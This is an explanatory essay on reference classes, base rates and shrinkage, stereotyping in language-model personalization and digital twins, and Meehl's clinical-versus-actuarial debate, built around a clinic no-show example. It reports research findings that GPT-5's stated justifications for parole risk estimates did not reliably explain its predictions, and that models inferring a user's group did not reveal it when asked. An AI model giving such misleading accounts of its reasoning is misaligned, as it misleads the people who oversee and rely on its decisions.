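Höltgen, writing in September 2026, argues that no method reveals a person's true individual probability. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method that selects some facts about the situation and turns them into a number. When doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably looked up the rate for women with her genetic mutation. Other doctors might have selected other facts and given another figure. Höltgen thinks it was right to call 87% her own risk, provided one understands that the figure depends on the method. In Höltgen's view, people should choose a method whose predictions add up correctly over the cases they care about.

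This is good advice for a clinic that wants to keep its total losses low over a year, but it helps less with Dana. Before reconciliation, the clinic's two models both predict the right totals for patients under 30 and for those who booked more than a month ahead, yet they lead to opposite decisions about Dana's slot. A clinic that cares about both groups would have no reason to prefer either model until it looked at patients who belong to both. Höltgen suggests judging general policies instead of single actions, but admits that this is harder when someone faces only a few serious choices, such as how to treat breast cancer. Such a patient doesn't make enough similar decisions for the errors to balance out. Höltgen is right that there may be no true class to discover, but the patient still needs a reason to rely on one figure instead of another.

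### How a prompt selects the class

An ordinary statistical model takes a fixed list of inputs, so anyone can see which facts it uses to tell people apart. A language-model agent works from whatever its prompt contains. If the only fact about Dana in the prompt is Dana's age, 27, the agent can at best estimate a rate for young patients; if it is that Dana booked six weeks ago, the relevant rate is the one for early bookings. The agent may then decide whether to double-book without ever mentioning a reference class, although the facts in the prompt already determine one. In Höltgen's terms, writing the prompt is part of the prediction method.

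Several people can influence this choice without noticing. A software supplier decides which fields of a patient's file to copy into the prompt, and a receptionist decides what to put in a request. The agent makes further choices when it opens one file and not another or shortens a long record into a note.

Roth and Tolbert recount how the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was walking through his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so judging by race alone, it might have been likely that he was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin didn't. The woman could see this and ignored it. An agent whose prompt included Franklin's race but not what he was wearing could make the same mistake and have no way to notice it.

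If a prompt adds Dana's booking date to Dana's age, the estimate should usually change, because Dana is then compared with a different group. The estimate should stay the same if the prompt only replaces "27 years old" with "aged 27". Language models sometimes change their estimates when only the wording changes. In the census experiment by Shah and colleagues, a new label for the same place changed the models' population estimates. The two labels usually describe areas of different sizes, so the models may have responded to the label's usual meaning.

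A detail with little bearing on the outcome can also have an effect, as left-handedness did in the experiment on trust. By Salmon's standard, the agent should leave such a detail out of the class unless records show that it changes the rate. Neither experiment shows how far such a detail would move an estimate of Dana's attendance, but near the clinic's threshold even a small shift could change the decision.

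## Weighing a group rate against facts about the person

An agent that knows enough about Dana may not need to decide which group to compare Dana with. Dana's record of 1 missed appointment in 12, or 8%, is too short to rely on alone, but it adds information that is missing from both the 30% rate for young patients and the 45% rate for early bookings. The agent needs an estimate between Dana's own rate and the group's, which it can get from a standard calculation.

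### Adding the record to the rate

The calculation treats the group's rate as if it were a number of past observations of the same person. Suppose the agent counts it as worth 10 appointments. A rate of 30% then stands for 3 missed appointments in 10, and the agent adds Dana's 1 in 12:

(3 + 1) / (10 + 12) = 4 / 22, or about 18%

If the agent starts from the 45% rate instead, it gets:

(4.5 + 1) / (10 + 12) = 5.5 / 22, or 25%

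The two group rates are 15 points apart, but the estimates are only 7 points apart. Both estimates are below the clinic's 40% threshold, so the agent doesn't double-book Dana's slot whichever group it starts from. It would double-book only if the group's rate were above 78%. The unknown rate for young patients who also booked early matters less too. It could have been 20% or 55%, but even 55% leads to an estimate of about 30%.

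In general, if the group's rate is *m* and the agent counts it as worth *k* observations, a person who has missed *x* of *n* appointments gets the estimate:

(*k* × *m* + *x*) / (*k* + *n*)

The person's own record has a weight of *n* / (*n* + *k*) in this estimate, and the group's rate has the rest. Dana's record has a weight of 12/22, or 55%. The weight is 17% for a patient with 2 past appointments and 90% for one with 90. For a new patient, the estimate is the group's rate. Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it shrinks the difference between the person's observed rate and the group's.

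The right value of *k* depends on how much the members of the group differ. If every young patient had the same 30% chance of missing an appointment, Dana's good record would be luck, and the best estimate would stay at 30% however long the record was. If some young patients are very reliable and others very unreliable, a patient's record is very informative and *k* should be small. Dana's estimate is 10% with *k* = 1 and 28% with *k* = 100.

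The clinic can estimate *k* from its own files by measuring how much the observed rates vary among young patients with twelve past appointments. If the variance of those rates is twice what luck alone would produce, *k* should be 10. A larger variance calls for a smaller *k*. This method assumes that the patients' true chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

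The calculation also assumes that the past appointments resemble the next one. If Dana booked the previous twelve only a few days ahead, the agent should give them less weight when judging an appointment booked more than a month ahead.

### Adding a fact about this appointment

Suppose the clinic phones Dana the day before, and Dana confirms. In the clinic's experience, people who come are ten times as likely to have confirmed as people who don't come. Bayes' rule takes this into account by multiplying the odds of an outcome by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the outcome will happen, divided by its probability if it won't.

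Dana's 18% chance of missing the appointment equals odds of about 4 to 18. People who will miss an appointment are a tenth as likely to confirm it as people who will attend, so Dana's confirmation lowers the odds to 0.4 to 18, a probability of about 2%. If the agent starts from the other group's rate of 25%, it gets about 3%, so the choice of group hardly matters after such strong evidence.

The answer depends heavily on the factor of ten. Suppose 90% of the people who come had confirmed, but so had 60% of those who don't come. The ratio is then only 1.5, and Dana's risk falls from 18% to 13%. An agent that sees "confirmed" in the file, but doesn't know how often people confirm and then stay away, can't tell which calculation applies. The factor should also hold among patients with records like Dana's. If reliable patients are the ones who confirm, part of the factor of ten repeats what the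 record already showed, and the agent would count the same evidence twice. (Occasionally a single rare fact makes the rate and the record irrelevant, as in the broken-leg cases that the next section discusses.)

### How people and models handle base rates

People often do this calculation badly. In a 1973 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told some participants that the descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. By Bayes' rule, someone who answers 50% when there are 30 engineers should answer about 84% when there are 70. This error is called base-rate neglect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes that people do better with counts, such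 as "9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease", than with probabilities.

People can also rely less on stereotypes when they have facts about the person. In experiments that Anne Locksley and colleagues published in 1980, people judged a man and a woman about equally assertive after reading that each had behaved assertively, even though they thought men in general were more assertive. Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg argued in 1990 that people first judge someone by category, and then as an individual only if they have the information and motivation to do so.

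Language models have become good at textbook versions of the problem. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on ten questions about beliefs that people tend to get wrong. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included base-rate neglect in a much broader set of tests and found that larger models were generally more rational.

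Jhang tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on newly written problems. In half of the problems, a test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the base rate is 1%, a positive result has an 8% chance of being a true case. That chance rises to 50% at a base rate of 10%, and to 79% at 30%. A model that neglected base rates would give similar answers in all three cases. The models' answers rose with the base rate almost exactly as they should, and the errors were small.

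Smaller models did worse when the same kind of numbers appeared in a story. In a pilot with four such stories, GPT-4o mini missed the correct probability by 11 points on average, and Qwen3-8B, which had done well on the structured problems, missed it by 30. When the prompt told GPT-4o mini to focus on updating from the starting rate, its error fell to 6 points. Four stories is a very small sample, and the results don't show how a model like GPT-6.1 Sol would do on them.

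In all these problems, the prompt states how reliable the evidence is. An agent in a clinic usually has to work that out itself, and the models in Wu and Xiao's experiment with simulated patients often failed to do so. A model can therefore be able to apply Bayes' rule and still give a person's group the wrong weight.

### Predicting a person's values from a profile

Developers often personalize a model with a demographic profile, a short list of group memberships such as age, education and region. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked whether a model given this profile describes the person or only the group.

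They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people believe and care about, and selected 55 of its questions, five from each of eleven topics. Seven models then answered the questions under three conditions:

- With no information, the model answered from its own general perspective.
- With a profile, it answered for a person whose age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status the prompt listed.
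- With a dialogue, it first read a conversation of up to five turns in which the person asked a chatbot for advice about a career or investments. GPT-5 wrote the person's side of these 2,000 conversations, working from the same profile.

The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's real ones, averaged over all the people. They measured stereotyping with a homogenization rate, the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the center of their demographic group than their own answers are. A group's center is its median answer to each question. For a human baseline, the researchers compared people with other members of the same group. Either of the two is equally likely to be closer to the center, so the baseline is about 50%.

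In the table, accuracy with dialogue is the average for the two kinds of conversation. The last column compares the size of the group differences in the models' answers, when the models were given profiles, with the size of the real differences. A value of 1 means they were equally large.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue | Group differences |
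|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.95 |
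| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 1.46 |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. They also produced homogenization rates above 50% in six of the seven, including 80.8% for GPT-5.1. To check whether these rates depended on people's actual groups, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the group labels among the people 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. If a model gave everybody the same answers, the real labels would produce about the same rate as the shuffled ones. For five models, the rate with the real labels was higher than 95% of the shuffled rates on all six demographic attributes. The researchers conclude that these models became more accurate by pulling people toward the center of their group, which they call "alignment by stereotyping".

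When a dialogue replaced the profile, homogenization fell in every model, to 32.4% in GPT-5.1. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation helps a model treat people as individuals, and they advise developers to store a user's past conversations instead of demographic labels.

### What closeness to the group average can show

The experiment shows that profiles move these models' answers toward the person's group, but not that the answers move too far. Any good estimate from limited facts moves toward the group, as the sound calculation for Dana did when it raised the estimate from 8% to 18%.

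Suppose a group's answers to a survey question average 5 on a ten-point scale and have a variance of 4, and the other facts in the profile explain a quarter of this variance. The best possible guesses from those facts then have a variance of 1 and an average squared error of 3. The best guesses vary less than people's actual answers unless the facts determine the answers completely.

If the answers follow a bell curve, then for 73% of people these ideal guesses are closer to the group's average than the person's own answer is. If the facts explain only a tenth of the variance, the share is 81%. These figures are for a single question. Over 55 questions, chance differences tend to cancel out, so the ideal guesser's homogenization rate would be higher. GPT-5.1's rate of 80.8% is therefore no higher than you would expect from a model that used the profiles perfectly.

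The human baseline doesn't help with decisions about an individual, because one member of a group is a poor predictor of another. A model could match the human spread by adding random variation to its guesses, but in the example this would double the average squared error from 3 to 6. Researchers simulating a realistic population may accept the larger error, but an agent deciding about one person should not.

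Passing the permutation test shows only that the real group labels made a difference. An ideal guesser would pass it too, since its answers would follow the person's real group. Qwen2.5 7B's rate with the real labels was 69.4%, but this was on average only 1.66 standard deviations above the rates with shuffled labels. Much of the 69.4% probably came from the model giving middling answers to everyone.

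The result with dialogues is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.613 with profiles, 0.584 with no information about the person, 0.574 with investment dialogues and 0.539 with career dialogues. Three other models were also less accurate with either kind of dialogue than with no information. Their answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the individual's. This isn't surprising, because GPT-5 invented the conversations from the profile, and any personal detail it added had no connection with the real respondent's values.

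Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from the PRISM dataset. In three of the four models tested, answers based on these conversations were further from the group's center than answers based on profiles. But the test measured only this distance, so it can't show whether the answers were closer to what those users believed.

Other results would be better evidence of misuse:

- The model exaggerates the differences between groups. The best guesses for a group's members have the same average as the members' real answers, so they leave the gap between two groups unchanged.
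- The model pulls people too far toward the average. Researchers could collect everyone whom the model puts 1 point above the group's average and look at their real answers. If those people are really 2 points above it on average, the model has underused the facts about them.
- The model sticks with the group when the prompt contains a personal fact that settles the question.

The last column of the table contains evidence of the first kind. Four models made group differences at least 40% larger than they really are, and QwQ-32B made them 77% larger. These models seem to stereotype. GPT-5.1 has one of the highest homogenization rates, but it made the differences 5% smaller.

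A small additional experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the profile together with statements based on the person's own survey answers, for example that the user strongly values family. The model's homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Good guesses should vary more when the model has more true facts about the person, so the rise could mean that it used the statements to reinforce a stereotype, or that its answers became less erratic. The accuracy of the answers would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports only the homogenization rate.

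A different experiment found much larger exaggeration. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked for the words that came to mind. They asked other people to predict the words that members of a group, such as Republicans or city dwellers, would choose. They gave two models the same tasks, then tested how accurately a classifier could identify, from the words alone, which of two groups the words came from or described. Random guessing would score 50%.

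Real Republicans and Democrats chose such similar words that the classifier identified their party only 49% of the time. It was right 65% of the time on people's predictions about the two parties, and 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini's. For city and country dwellers, the figures were 51%, 75% and 95%. People exaggerated differences that barely existed, and the model exaggerated them much more. It did so when the prompt asked about the group. When told to answer as a member of one party, GPT-4o mini produced words that the classifier identified correctly only 51% of the time. Both models in this study are old and small, but the pattern is a reason to have an agent look up young patients' attendance when it can, rather than rely on its own prediction of how young patients usually behave.

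### Digital twins

If a profile contains too little information, a developer can supply more. A digital twin is a language model that receives extensive data about one real person and answers new questions as that person would. Digital twins are a good test of whether models can use facts about an individual, because the prompt contains so many of them.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking, finances and background. They then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions. To score accuracy, they divided the average error by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1, so being off by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and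 the people's answers to each question.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by 0.002, which could be chance. It raised the correlation more. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example in which two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on all the data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point on average, but only the second pair gets the order right. A clinic needs only the right order to choose its ten riskiest patients to telephone, but to compare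 each patient's risk with a 40% threshold, it also needs the risk levels to be right.

The full twins' answers were also much closer to those of the demographic twins than to those of the real people, which Peng and colleagues see as evidence of stereotyping. The objection to the homogenization rate applies here too, and this study includes a comparison that tests it. The researchers trained a standard statistical model on the same facts, together with up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's real answers stayed below 0.29, and its accuracy was only slightly better with all the data than with demographics alone. The 500 answers apparently do little to predict how someone will answer an unrelated question. The twins left some of the available information unused, but no method could have predicted much from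 these facts.

The twins ranked people about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 180 participants' answers to the same question, though the twins had been given no answers to that question. In accuracy, they matched a statistical model trained on about 75 participants.

Some earlier results look much more favorable. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to a large American social survey about 85% as consistently as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that the correlation reported in that study was calculated across each person's answers to many questions. Most people agree with some statements and disagree with others, so even a generic respondent scores well on this measure, as the models with no information did in the experiment on values.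 The measure therefore doesn't show whether the twins capture differences between people. The interviews may also be better data than questionnaires, but other researchers can't check this because the interviews aren't public.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They rebuilt 12 behavioral studies with digital twins and found that the twins could reproduce an average effect but gave little information about who differed from it. Shuffling such twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to survey. Training a model on human behavior may help more. Wang and colleagues cite Centaur, which predicts the behavior of new participants in psychology experiments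 better than earlier methods, although Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built their twins on it.

Errors tend to be largest for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 users. The models then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user, and the researchers compared the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the user's real ones. GPT-4's scores for openness to experience were off by 0.50 points on average when it answered one item at a time. The error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

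Larger errors at the extremes don't prove misuse either, because ideal guesses produce them too. In the survey example with an average of 5, a person whose true answer is 9 gets an ideal guess of 6 on average, 3 points too low, while the guess for a person whose true answer is 5 is right on average. But GPT-4's errors were very uneven. Half of these users scored 4.25 or more on openness, so a model that assumed everyone was open would do well at the top and badly at the bottom. Two of the small models did slightly better than GPT-4 without reading any posts, with an average error of 0.47, so the posts evidently contributed little.

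Di Cursi and colleagues also put the user's real personality scores in the prompt and asked the models to fill in the questionnaire to match. The models had nothing to estimate, so caution can't explain answers that moved toward the average. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism at all levels, and less consistently for the other three traits. The small models often did well for people with scores in the middle but stayed close to the population baselines for people with scores at one end or the other. The small models' results are clearer evidence that a model can fail to use a personal fact than any measure of closeness to a group. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers expect newer ones to do better in this condition.

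### Groups that a model infers for itself

Even when the prompt doesn't state a person's group, a model may infer it from what the person talks about and adapt its answers accordingly. Researchers call this implicit personalization. Age and gender may therefore still affect a decision after an operator removes them from a patient's file.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied this in three small open models with 14,000 scripted conversations. A simulated user introduced themselves and asked for advice in six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were neutral in some conversations and stereotypically associated with a particular age, gender, race or social class in others. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model inferred the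 user belonged to.

When the user didn't state a race but mentioned foods and hobbies associated with Asian people, the probe detected "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the user asked directly, with a question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An operator who asks an agent what it has assumed about a patient may likewise get an answer that doesn't reveal the assumption.

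A hobby can be legitimate evidence of a person's gender. If most people who take up clothing design are women, a clothing designer whose gender is unknown is more likely to be a woman. But once users have stated their gender, their hobbies should make almost no difference. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this by having users state one identity and then discuss topics associated with another. Stating an identity reduced the effect of the topics but didn't remove it. According to the probe, Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. When white users discussed stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe detected the stereotyped group in Gemma more often than the one the user had stated. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions about gender, mentions of the stereotyped group rose by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the groups.

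This meets the third condition for misuse, since the model still gives weight to the person's group after the person has supplied the deciding fact. It is only partial evidence about agents, because a probe detects what information a model contains, and the model may not use all of it when it acts. The conversations were also artificial, with one stereotyped topic after another.

When the user had stated an identity, the researchers could largely correct the problem by using the probe to push the models' internal activity toward the stated group. The models' assumptions then matched that group in at least 77% of conversations. When the user hadn't stated an identity, the researchers pushed the activity toward "no information". This generally didn't work, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

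## Statistical rules, expert judgment and language models

The 18% estimate of Dana's risk came from a formula. A receptionist who knows Dana could read the same file and form an impression instead. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert impressions for about a century. Language models complicate the comparison because a model can read the file and estimate the risk without a formula fitted to past patients or any experience of treating them.

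### Meehl's question

Actuarial prediction follows a fixed rule based on past outcome rates, while clinical judgment comes from a person who weighs the case informally. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of the two is more accurate. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl asked this under three conditions:

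- The question has only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole if released.
- Both sides have the same data. The data can include interviews and an expert's own observations, as long as somebody has put them into a form the rule can use.
- The more accurate side is the one that does better on average over many cases.

Meehl thought that experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. But some psychologists doubted that they could learn anything about one person from group rates, even when the question was simple. In 1942 Gordon Allport considered a delinquent from a broken home, in a population where 80% of such delinquents offend again. He denied that this delinquent had an 80% chance of doing so. Allport argued that the person either will or won't reoffend, and that somebody who knew all the causes in that person's life could predict which. He wrote that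 the person's chances depend on "the pattern of his life" and not on frequencies in the population.

The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of criticism well in 1952. If every patient were unique, Hill argued, a doctor's experience would be as useless as a table of statistics, because doctors also choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients, sometimes only two or three. Nobody on a parole board has full knowledge of the causes, though Allport may be right that such knowledge would settle the matter. An expert who knows more than the group rate should use the extra facts, and Meehl asked how well experts do this in practice.

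### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison Meehl found was a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted how many were favorable. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

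Prison psychiatrists also made predictions about the same men. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, put the sample at 3,000 parolees and report that three psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man. Recht gives figures for two of the psychiatrists. Of the men one psychiatrist expected to violate parole, 30% did so, and for the other psychiatrist it was 51%. The count, which required only simple addition, also scored 51%, so in these figures it only matched the better psychiatrist at predicting failure.

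A 1941 study of electroshock therapy found a larger gap. A hospital's psychiatrists predicted how well each patient would respond, and a researcher made the same prediction by adding up scores on a 30-item scale. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Many of the items were psychiatric impressions, including ratings of the patient's character, so the psychiatrists apparently observed useful things about their patients but combined them badly.

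Extra information did not necessarily help the experts either. In 1943, college counselors predicted students' grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record did about as well for women and better for men.

William Grove later led a review of 136 studies that compared expert predictions with mechanical ones. Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By this standard, the mechanical predictions were more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. The full version of the review, published in 2000, found almost the same split. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons, of which 52% favored the statistical method,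 10% favored the expert and 38% were about even.

In most of Grove's studies, the experts had all the information the rule used and more, which favored them. More experienced experts did no better relative to the rule. Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field where experts reliably did better than the rule, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl suggest that chance and the experts' extra information explain these results.

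The reviews are strong evidence that experts rarely beat a workable rule by much, but weaker evidence that experts are bad at prediction, since experts and rules did about equally well in nearly half the studies. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favor of the rule because it usually costs less. The reviews also cover only problems for which somebody had a rule to test.

### Why scoring by averages favors the rule

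Recht argues that this outcome follows almost by definition from Meehl's third condition. The argument has four steps:

1. Put everybody with identical recorded data *x* into one group. Let *q*<sub>x</sub> be the share of the group who have the outcome.
2. A method that uses only the recorded data must give everybody in the group the same prediction, *p*.
3. Choose a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*) for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The group's average penalty is then *q*<sub>x</sub> *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*<sub>x</sub>) *S*(*p*, 0).
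4. The average penalty for the whole population is the average of these group penalties, weighted by the size of each group. The way to minimize it is to choose the best *p* for each group separately.

The only information about the individuals in the third step's expression is their group's outcome rate, so the best prediction depends only on that rate and the chosen penalty. If the penalty is the squared difference used in the Brier score, the best prediction equals that rate.

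In the clinic, 30 of the 80 patients under 30 who booked more than a month ahead missed their appointments. Predicting 37.5% for all 80 gives an average penalty of 0.234, the lowest possible when every patient gets the same prediction. Predicting 20% for all of them gives 0.265, as does predicting 55%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the second step. Suppose a receptionist predicts 20% for half of these patients and 55% for the other half. If the receptionist divided them at random, the average penalty is again 0.265. But if 8 of the first 40 and 22 of the second 40 miss their appointments, the penalty is only 0.204, and the receptionist beats the rule. Unless this is luck, the receptionist must be using information outside the recorded data, such as how people sounded on the telephone. Once the clinic records that information, a rule can use it too.

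Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best. This explains why the reviews reach such consistent results, but the reviews were still needed because the derivation uses the rate among the very people whose outcomes are still unknown. A real rule has to use past rates, which may come from too few cases or may have changed. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become inaccurate within years. An expert who notices that the rates have changed could do better than an outdated rule.

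The derivation also does not determine which data to record, so it leaves the reference class problem open. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. The paper proposes a "lowest-risk policy" for cases in which equally accurate models disagree about a prisoner. These models score equally under Meehl's method, but the choice between them could affect whether a prisoner is released.

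Recht also objects that doctors and judges often consider benefits the score doesn't count, and that the person affected cares more about their own outcome than about the average. For example, the clinic counts an unnecessary second booking as a loss of 2 units, but that figure may not include Dana's wasted morning in a crowded waiting room. A clinic could add this to its calculation, but a judge's mercy would be harder to include. Recht also warns that constant use of rules can erode expertise and make people complacent. These are reasons to be careful about where to use a rule, but they don't make an expert's forecast more accurate.

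### Broken-leg cases

Meehl recognized that an expert can notice something no table contains. In his best-known example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero. In a broken-leg case, a rare fact about the person makes the usual statistical prediction irrelevant. If a note in Dana's file reads "admitted to hospital this morning", the agent should ignore the 18% and release the slot.

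Meehl argued that we can record how often experts are right when they overrule the table because a case looks unusual. If they do worse than the table in those cases, we should ignore their exceptions.

Suppose the receptionist picks out 20 patients and insists that they will miss their appointments, though the clinic's formula gives each an 18% chance of doing so. If 15 of them do, double-booking all 20 slots costs the clinic 10 units, because 5 patients come, while following the formula would cost 45. If only 4 do, double-booking costs 32 units and following the formula costs 12. A clinic that records these outcomes can learn whether to trust the exceptions made by a receptionist or an agent.

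The reviews suggest that people claim too many exceptions. In most of the studies Grove reviewed, the experts had extra information that could have helped them spot real exceptions, yet they rarely beat the rule. Either real exceptions were too rare to affect the average, or the experts' false alarms cancelled out their successes.

Meehl's demand is most useful for hunches, such as a feeling that a patient sounds unreliable. It is less necessary when we understand why a fact overrides the rate. For example, a clinic doesn't need twenty earlier admissions to know that a patient who is in hospital can't come to an appointment.

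### Margins of error for one person

In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke made a statistical version of Allport's objection. They argued that actuarial scales for predicting violence are too imprecise to be useful for judging one offender, even if they work for groups. They calculated a margin of error for the rate of violence in each risk group, using a standard formula that depends on the number of people observed. They then set that number to 1 to calculate a margin for an individual.

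If 120 of a clinic's 400 young patients miss their appointments, the formula gives a 95% margin of about 26% to 35% around the rate of 30%. With a sample size of 1 instead of 400, the margin runs from 2% to 90%. If this were the right margin for Dana, the clinic's figure would be almost useless.

In 2015 the statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid concluded that the argument was seriously mistaken. The formula measures how far an observed rate may be from the true rate, given how many people the researchers counted. The clinic counted 400 people, and the sample size is still 400 when the clinic decides about one of them. One patient can't have an observed rate of 30%, because a single appointment is either kept or missed. The 30% already expresses the uncertainty about which will happen.

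Imrey and Dawid are right about the calculation, but a margin of 26% to 35% describes the average for young patients, and Dana's own chance could easily be outside it if young patients differ a lot. The clinic can use repeated records to estimate how much they differ, as it did to decide how heavily to weigh Dana's attendance. The group's rate and size alone are not enough to calculate this. A court therefore makes a mistake too if it reads a narrow margin as the range for a particular offender.

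### Where language models fit

A language model resembles both the statistical rules and the experts in Meehl's comparison. Its answers are mechanical in the sense that an algorithm produces them. But when it estimates a risk without special training, nobody has fitted its estimates to the outcomes of similar cases, so it isn't an actuarial rule. Like an expert, it can read a messy file, apply general knowledge and offer reasons. It also weakens one of the expert's old advantages, because a person no longer has to turn free text into numbers.

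In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) tested this on parole decisions. They gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with those of a machine-learning model that used 91 facts from administrative records and was trained on 4,000 cases. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the trained model, although it had not been trained on arrest outcomes for this task.

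This result is notable, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 weighs evidence better than a formula. The transcripts may contain useful information that the administrative records lack, so the comparison doesn't meet Meehl's condition of equal data. A formula that could use the same details might do as well. Chance could also have had a large effect, since there were only 113 cases. If a method is right 70% of the time in a sample that size, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and testing seven models makes it more likely that one will come out ahead by chance.

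Laqueur and Copus also found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. A parole board could read a persuasive explanation of why someone is dangerous, even though it has little to do with how the model reached its estimate. Human experts may have the same problem, but an actuarial count such as Burgess's doesn't, because anyone can check it by adding up the favorable facts.

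Other evidence on reoffending is less favorable to language models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a study by Mallari and colleagues in which language models generally did worse than traditional models and human judges. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions about defendants added nothing to the facts already on record. But this was a hard test, because none of the recorded facts predicted reoffending well either.

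### Predictions about patients

Medical records allow larger tests. Most measure how well a method ranks patients by risk, using a score called the AUC. This is the chance that the method predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who dies than for a randomly chosen patient who survives. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

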